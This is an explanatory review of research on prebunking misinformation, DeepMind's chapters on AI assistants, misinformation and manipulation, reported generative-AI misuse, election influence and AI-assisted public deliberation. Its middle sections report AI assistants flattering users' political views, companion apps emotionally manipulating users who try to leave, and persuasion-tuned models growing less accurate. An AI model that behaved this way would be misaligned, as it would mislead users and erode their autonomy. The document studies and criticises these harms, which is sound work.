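Goldberg and several of her 2022 co-authors also tried to measure what people do after seeing a prebunk. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two campaigns on Twitter, now X, in September 2021 and September 2022. The researchers identified 967,640 followers of accounts whose tweets Twitter's volunteer reviewers had flagged as misleading. They targeted half with a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and the rest with an unrelated video, then tracked what both groups posted.

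They found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47 per cent of the links that each group posted led to unreliable sites. But this is weak evidence against the video, because Twitter's privacy system directed only about 30 per cent of the ads to accounts on the list, and only about a quarter of the targets saw them. At most 7.5 per cent of the tracked accounts had seen a video, and the researchers could not tell which ones, so any effect would have been diluted more than thirteenfold. Some analyses produced significant results, but these could disappear or reverse when the researchers changed the time window.

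Roozenbeek and colleagues also doubt that a better experiment would find a large change in sharing. The lesson can only reduce sharing among people who share falsehoods by mistake, pay attention to the ad and then encounter a falsehood before they forget the lesson. Many people who share misinformation do so out of habit or for political reasons, so few are left to influence. But people who never share anything may still benefit from believing less misinformation.

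A newer trial on Instagram looks much more encouraging. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues describe it in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026). They worked with Jigsaw, which paid for the study, and the American charity Reality Team. Goldberg helped plan the study but is not an author. In February 2025, a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The researchers chose this age group because recent studies had found younger people more susceptible to misinformation, which is roughly the opposite of the reasoning behind the European campaign.

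Between one and ten days later, users answered a poll on whether an invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma, the only two options. Of those who had watched at least half of the ad, 59.6 per cent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2 per cent of a control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the difference was 22 points.

Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the control group. This was a sensible substitute, but they polled only those treated users who had watched half of the ad, about 12 per cent of the people it reached, and did not filter the control group in a similar way. The treated users were also two and a half times as likely to answer the poll (0.85 per cent against 0.34), which suggests that they were more interested to begin with.

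That could also explain why the benefit did not fade. A lesson should wear off somewhat over five months, as it did within a month in some of the laboratory experiments, but a difference between two kinds of people can last indefinitely. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short lesson about one tactic is easier to remember. The trial cannot distinguish between these two explanations, particularly because the people who answered in July were probably not the ones who had answered in February.

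Even if the ad caused the whole 21-point gain among 12 per cent of users, its average effect across everyone it reached was about 2.6 points, assuming it did nothing for people who scrolled past. That is much closer to the European result than the headline figure is.

The Instagram trial is the most recent of these campaigns. Both 2026 papers report on work from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show whether Google is still running prebunking campaigns in 2026.

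### Small effects, self-measurement and responsibility

Supporters usually answer the complaint that these effects are small by saying that ads are cheap and reach millions of people. Spending a dollar on an extra correct answer is reasonable if the answer reflects a skill that people later use, but results from the Twitter campaigns were too noisy to show whether they do. A lesson that fades within weeks also needs repeating before each election. Supporters accept this and recommend short booster videos, which add to the cost.

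Google also has a stake in the results. It owns YouTube, pays for much of the research and employs some of the authors. Biddlestone and colleagues say it also measured the live European campaign. But outside academics worked on the main studies, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance and made their data public. They also published unwelcome findings, including the missed threshold on YouTube and the mistakes on neutral posts in Europe. The promotional accounts deserve more caution, because Moonshot says its videos worked in every EU country it studied, while the paper on the same experiment describes small and uneven effects.

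Another objection is that prebunking makes users responsible for a problem that platforms help create. The 2022 paper cites research finding that YouTube's recommendations tend to promote extremist "gurus" who use these tactics. Van der Linden told Klepper that technology companies like prebunking because it avoids subjects that are easily politicised. It also requires less of them than changing what they recommend. Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's chief executive, replied in The Independent that prebunking is meant to complement Google's other efforts against misinformation, which answers the objection only if those efforts continue.

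Jon Roozenbeek, who led the 2022 study, has made more cautious claims about prebunking than much of the publicity. In Meyer (2023), *Google is using 'prebunking' to fight misinformation*, he says that prebunking is promising but no panacea, because people forget the lessons unless someone repeats them. He expects more from measures that change the whole system, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with disinformation. But he thinks those measures carry more risk. An ad explaining false dichotomies violates nobody's rights, but a platform that tried to remove all misinformation would also delete a lot of legitimate speech.

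## What AI may do to persuasion and the information ecosystem

Prebunking ads teach people to recognise manipulation in what other people publish. A chatbot's answer is harder to scrutinise because the chatbot writes it for one person and usually nobody else sees it. In April 2024, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long paper on how such systems might affect their users and society. It defines an advanced AI assistant as an AI agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations.

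Goldberg co-wrote Chapter 16, "Misinformation", with Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and Josh Goldstein. The chapter concerns the information ecosystem, meaning the sources, platforms, tools and habits through which a society produces, spreads and judges information. Its conclusions are forecasts of harms that AI assistants might cause, based on existing research rather than a new experiment.

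### Four ways assistants could do harm

The first forecast is that people may trust AI assistants more than they should. People believe friends and relatives more readily than strangers, and a personalised assistant can come to seem like a friend. Users who find it competent at other tasks may also accept what it says about the world. But language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make up plausible falsehoods, and someone who does not know how a model produces its answers has little reason to check them.

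An assistant may also learn to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train models by asking people to rate answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, the training rewards agreement. An assistant that remembers a user's politics could match its answers to their views more precisely. Someone who asks whether a tax cut worked might hear mostly the evidence that suits their party, and become harder to correct later. At the extreme, Goldberg and her co-authors imagine people letting an assistant vote for them.

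People who never use an assistant could suffer too, if easily generated text, images and video crowd out better material. Journalists and experts would have more to check. Readers who know that fakes are common may also stop believing genuine material, which lets a politician dismiss a real recording as synthetic (the "liar's dividend"). The chapter adds that people may turn to assistants to cope with the volume, which could make what everyone reads more alike. This is in some tension with the worry that assistants will give each user a separate version of reality, but both could happen if assistants draw on the same narrow range of ideas while flattering each user's politics.

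The last forecast is about propaganda. Goldberg and her co-authors cite Hassoun's finding that people who spread misinformation post often and repetitively. Repetition makes a false claim more believable and a correction less effective. An assistant talks to the same person repeatedly, may have information about that person's fears, and can change its wording each time. Investigators can find a network of fake accounts because its posts are public, but they cannot easily see a private conversation. The chapter also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which language models produced persuasive misinformation in 78 of 100 cases, though producing such material is much easier than getting anyone to believe it.

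Goldberg and her co-authors acknowledge that researchers disagree about how common online misinformation is and whether it shapes political beliefs. The forecasts are therefore uncertain too. If the misinformation already online changes few minds, a larger supply might not change many more.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Chapter 9, "Influence", covers how an assistant might change someone's mind. Seliem El-Sayed, Sasha Brown and eight colleagues wrote it; Goldberg was not among them. They define rational persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's ability to reason, for example by offering reasons. Manipulation typically bypasses that ability by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias.

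A fitness assistant that explains how exercise protects the heart is persuading its user. If it plays on the user's worries about their body to keep them on the app, it is manipulating them. The user may exercise more in either case, so the result doesn't show which one occurred. El-Sayed and colleagues also discuss deception, which aims to create a false belief; coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative; and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. They say these categories can overlap.

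Persuasion that relies on false reasons is hard to classify. Suppose someone proposes a trip to the beach because the weather is nice, when it is actually raining. The listener may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues doubt that this counts as rational persuasion. The case matters for chatbots, which can write long, calm arguments that contain false facts. Jigsaw's lessons would be little help with such an argument, because it need not contain emotional language, scapegoating or false dichotomies.

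*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes Julian De Freitas's research on apps that people use for emotional support. Some of these apps send emotionally manipulative messages when users signal that they are about to leave, a moment that companies can exploit commercially. El-Sayed and colleagues had warned of this kind of behaviour in assistants trained to maximise engagement. A short lesson on emotional pressure might help users learn to notice it.

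### Remedies and their weaknesses

The misinformation chapter proposes four technical remedies and three for policymakers, and admits a weakness in each.

| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit what assistants can do, for example by stopping them from expressing political opinions | More capable models may develop abilities that nobody planned for, so developers must keep testing them |
| Detect AI-made content with classifiers and watermarks | People can evade detectors, which also do poorly on short texts and in languages other than English |
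| Limit personalisation and prompt users to think critically | Developers must be open about the prompts, or they could undermine users' autonomy |
| Make assistants cite sources and check facts | A capable model might pick the sources that people find persuasive, and some topics have few reliable ones |
| Ban political and malicious uses | Bans on political advertising may favour incumbents, and violations are harder to pin on anyone when assistants act independently |
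| Label AI content and make bots identify themselves | Critics say that California's law on bots lacks ways to enforce it |
| Teach the public how assistants work | Researchers still need to test prebunking against misinformation from personalised assistants |

AI-text detectors can be less reliable than their error rates may suggest. The chapter describes an OpenAI classifier that caught 26 per cent of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If 100 texts in a batch of 1,000 came from AI, it would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so about three in four flagged texts would be human-written. Better detectors would make fewer errors, but false alarms remain a problem wherever most of the texts are human-written.

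Goldberg and her co-authors support built-in prompts by citing the 2022 study of Jigsaw's videos, saying that such measures help people identify emotional manipulation and improve what they share. This overstates the evidence, because the study measured what people said they would share, and the videos were separate lessons that did not run inside a chatbot. They are more careful about public education, calling for more research on whether prebunking works against personalised assistants. The existing lessons may not transfer to assistants, because a hallucination need not involve any manipulation technique.

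### How young people judged chatbots

Fieldwork from the summer of 2023 supports the forecast about misplaced trust. In *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024), Xu, Le and colleagues, including Goldberg, studied 52 people aged 18 to 24, half in Bangalore and half in the New York area. Participants kept diaries of what they did and did not trust online. The researchers then visited them where they lived and interviewed them again remotely.

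Many participants treated ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as better search engines. They imagined that the chatbots scanned the internet and returned the best result, so they trusted the answers as they would a top search result. They also thought the chatbots summed up what everybody online was saying, which would save them from reading the comments.

Participants often tested a chatbot on a subject they knew well. Shanvi, a physiotherapist, first asked about physiotherapy. If the chatbot passed, they tended to conclude that it was reliable on other subjects too. This is risky because a model can do well on one subject and badly on another, and users are least able to notice mistakes on subjects they do not know. Talia, an American participant, used Bard to find case studies for work. When it named one she had never heard of, she doubted her own knowledge and did not suspect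 that Bard had made it up.

Participants knew that chatbots made mistakes. Chana, a student in India, pasted questions from a timed quiz into ChatGPT and got six out of ten right. She thought this was a bad score but kept using ChatGPT, because a Google search would not have given her answers in time.

Xu and colleagues also found that participants spent most of their time online in moods in which accuracy hardly mattered to them, such as "timepass", an Indian term for idle entertainment. In those moods, they were likely to ignore a reminder to check facts or be irritated by it. This is a problem for accuracy prompts, which rely on people caring about the truth once reminded of it. Participants welcomed a note about accuracy within the chatbot's answer, particularly when preparing for a debate or making a big decision, but they found warning banners annoying.

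The sample was small and urban, and the technology has changed since 2023. Many chatbots now search the web, so the participants' idea of how they work is less mistaken than it was then. But chatbots still describe what they find in their own words, and those descriptions can be wrong even when the sources are right.

### What people reported in the first wave of misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Goldberg also co-authored, examined reported incidents rather than forecasts. The team collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 through manual keyword searches and a tool that monitors news sites, blogs and social media. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, it had 191 cases. Two researchers independently identified the tactics in each report, resolved disagreements through discussion, and revised the categories as new patterns appeared.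 Where they could, they also recorded who was responsible and why, though they sometimes made educated guesses about motives.

Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using readily available AI capabilities, such as voice cloning. The rest were attacks on the AI systems, almost all by researchers looking for weaknesses. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, at about 22 per cent of those recorded. In one example, automated phone calls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden, apparently to discourage people from voting. Using AI to mass-produce or amplify content accounted for 13 per cent, and fabricating evidence for 12 per cent.

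The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 per cent), followed by making money from products and services (21 per cent), scams and fraud (18 per cent) and harassment (6 per cent). Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of reported cases, but the total in their table is 249 uses of tactics. A case that involved three tactics therefore counts three times, so the true shares of cases could differ somewhat.

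People used the same tactics for different goals. Impersonation appeared 22 times in scams and 20 times in attempts to influence opinion. In one scam, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several colleagues. Other cases were less clearly malicious, such as when consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. Most of the tactics were old, but AI made them cheaper and available to people with few technical skills.

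Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that media reports are a biased sample. Journalists prefer sensational stories and cannot report on undiscovered operations, so a fake video of a president is more likely to enter the dataset than a quiet attempt to steer people in private conversations. The team also left out unintended harm, such as hallucinations. The data are therefore relevant to the forecasts about propaganda and poor content, but cannot show whether users trust assistants too much or get answers that flatter their politics.

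Marchal and colleagues suggest extending prebunking to deceptive uses of AI. This seems more promising for cases like the finance worker's than for hallucinations, because an urgent request from a familiar face is a tactic people can learn to recognise.

### Elections and influence campaigns

Before the 2024 elections, Fortune (2023) quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni as expecting a "tsunami of misinformation", though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong.

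Goldberg's own statements from that period were more restrained. Visser (2024) interviewed her about prebunking and AI's role in it for *Beth Goldberg of Google/Jigsaw*, which quotes her calling the information environment around elections "often very volatile". She told TIME that prebunking "works like a vaccine". One video in the European campaign taught viewers to watch for audio or video that seemed manipulated or reused. The vaccine comparison is about prebunking in general, however, and she has set out her ideas on AI more fully in papers she co-wrote.

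The predicted wave of AI-generated election misinformation did not arrive. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes a smaller effect than first expected, although manipulated content did appear. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* compares the predictions with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, and describes the fears as overstated. That is plausible if attention limits the spread of falsehoods more than supply does, since people have limited time to read and anyone who wanted a false story about a candidate could already find one before AI.

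These elections are a weaker test of covert persuasion because private conversations leave no public trace. They also took place before people used chatbots as widely as they do now.

Influence campaigns have used AI alongside older methods. In one case that Marchal and colleagues collected, a large network of fake social media accounts defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind several covert campaigns, and that these campaigns had gained little audience engagement.

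The low engagement is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that AI will flood people with content, because a campaign that can produce endless comments still needs people to read and believe them. But OpenAI can only report the campaigns it has caught on its own service, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

There is stronger evidence that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them. In the podcast episode *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand, a Cornell professor who also worked with Pennycook on accuracy prompts, joins Rozenshtein and DiResta to discuss experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. The episode summary puts the shift at 3 to 10 percentage points among voters who favoured the other side (Scaling Laws, 2026). That would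 be enough to decide a close election if it carried over to actual votes, but the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and most voters would not sit through an argument with a campaign's bot.

According to the summary, the chatbots persuaded mainly by presenting facts and evidence and made little use of psychological tricks. This looks like what Chapter 9 calls rational persuasion, as long as the facts are true. But models trained to be more persuasive also became less accurate. One possible reason is that a model runs out of good evidence when it has to supply more and more of it. Users would have to check the claims to notice the errors.

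The same ability can also correct false beliefs. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss findings that chatbots can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories by talking through the evidence. Park and colleagues hoped platforms could do something close to this at scale. The findings also suggest that debunking can work on more people than their interviews implied, perhaps because a chatbot can answer the particular evidence a person finds convincing. Someone like Jennifer, who rejected every mainstream source, might still refuse to talk to a chatbot.

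These results support the forecast that assistants could move political opinion, which makes it more important who controls them. A company can change how its assistant argues by training it differently or by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. A slanted assistant would already have an audience in the users who bring it questions.

### AI for public discussion

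Goldberg's work also covers ways AI could improve public discussion. *AI and the future of digital public squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2024 and later came out in the journal *Collective Intelligence*, considers four uses of language models. They could help large groups hold a dialogue, promote posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, help communities moderate their own discussions, and support ways for users to prove that they are human. The last use is partly a defence against AI itself, since fake participants could otherwise swamp a discussion.

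Jigsaw has built tools for the first of these uses. People submit short statements online and vote on one another's. Jigsaw's software then identifies the topics, sorts each statement into one or more of them, and uses the votes to summarise where people agree and disagree. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used these methods in a public conversation about its future. Jigsaw's guide for other organisers has seven steps, from setting goals and recruiting participants to publishing a report and acting on it.

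The software saves people from reading thousands of comments, but it cannot make up for a poor turnout. If most participants are homeowners, an accurate summary will still mostly contain homeowners' views. A summary may also leave out an unusual opinion that a human reader would have noticed. This is a small-scale example of a concern raised in the chapter, that assistants will make ideas more alike.

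In early 2025, Jigsaw researchers interviewed 22 professional facilitators on six continents about what AI could do for group discussions. Beacock and Saltz (2025) present the results in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, co-written with Goldberg and several of the facilitators. They see uses for AI in giving more people access to facilitated discussions and summarising conversations as they happen, but want it to support facilitators without replacing them. Facilitators have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they also give practical reasons for it. For example, groups often reach agreement because people let go of earlier complaints, and an AI that records every word could bring those complaints back.

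Jigsaw now makes this work central to how it publicly describes itself. It says people want to shape the world more than they are able to, and offers AI-assisted town halls and nationwide focus groups as ways to narrow that gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* is more cautious, and says AI-mediated discussion needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances before it can deliver what its supporters hope for.

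The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the priorities of research on AI and democracy. Much of the prominent work focuses on reasoned debate and randomly selected citizens' assemblies, and AI labs have funded work inspired by these ideas. But most political argument happens among people who never signed up for a structured discussion, and they are also the most likely to encounter misinformation without a facilitator present.
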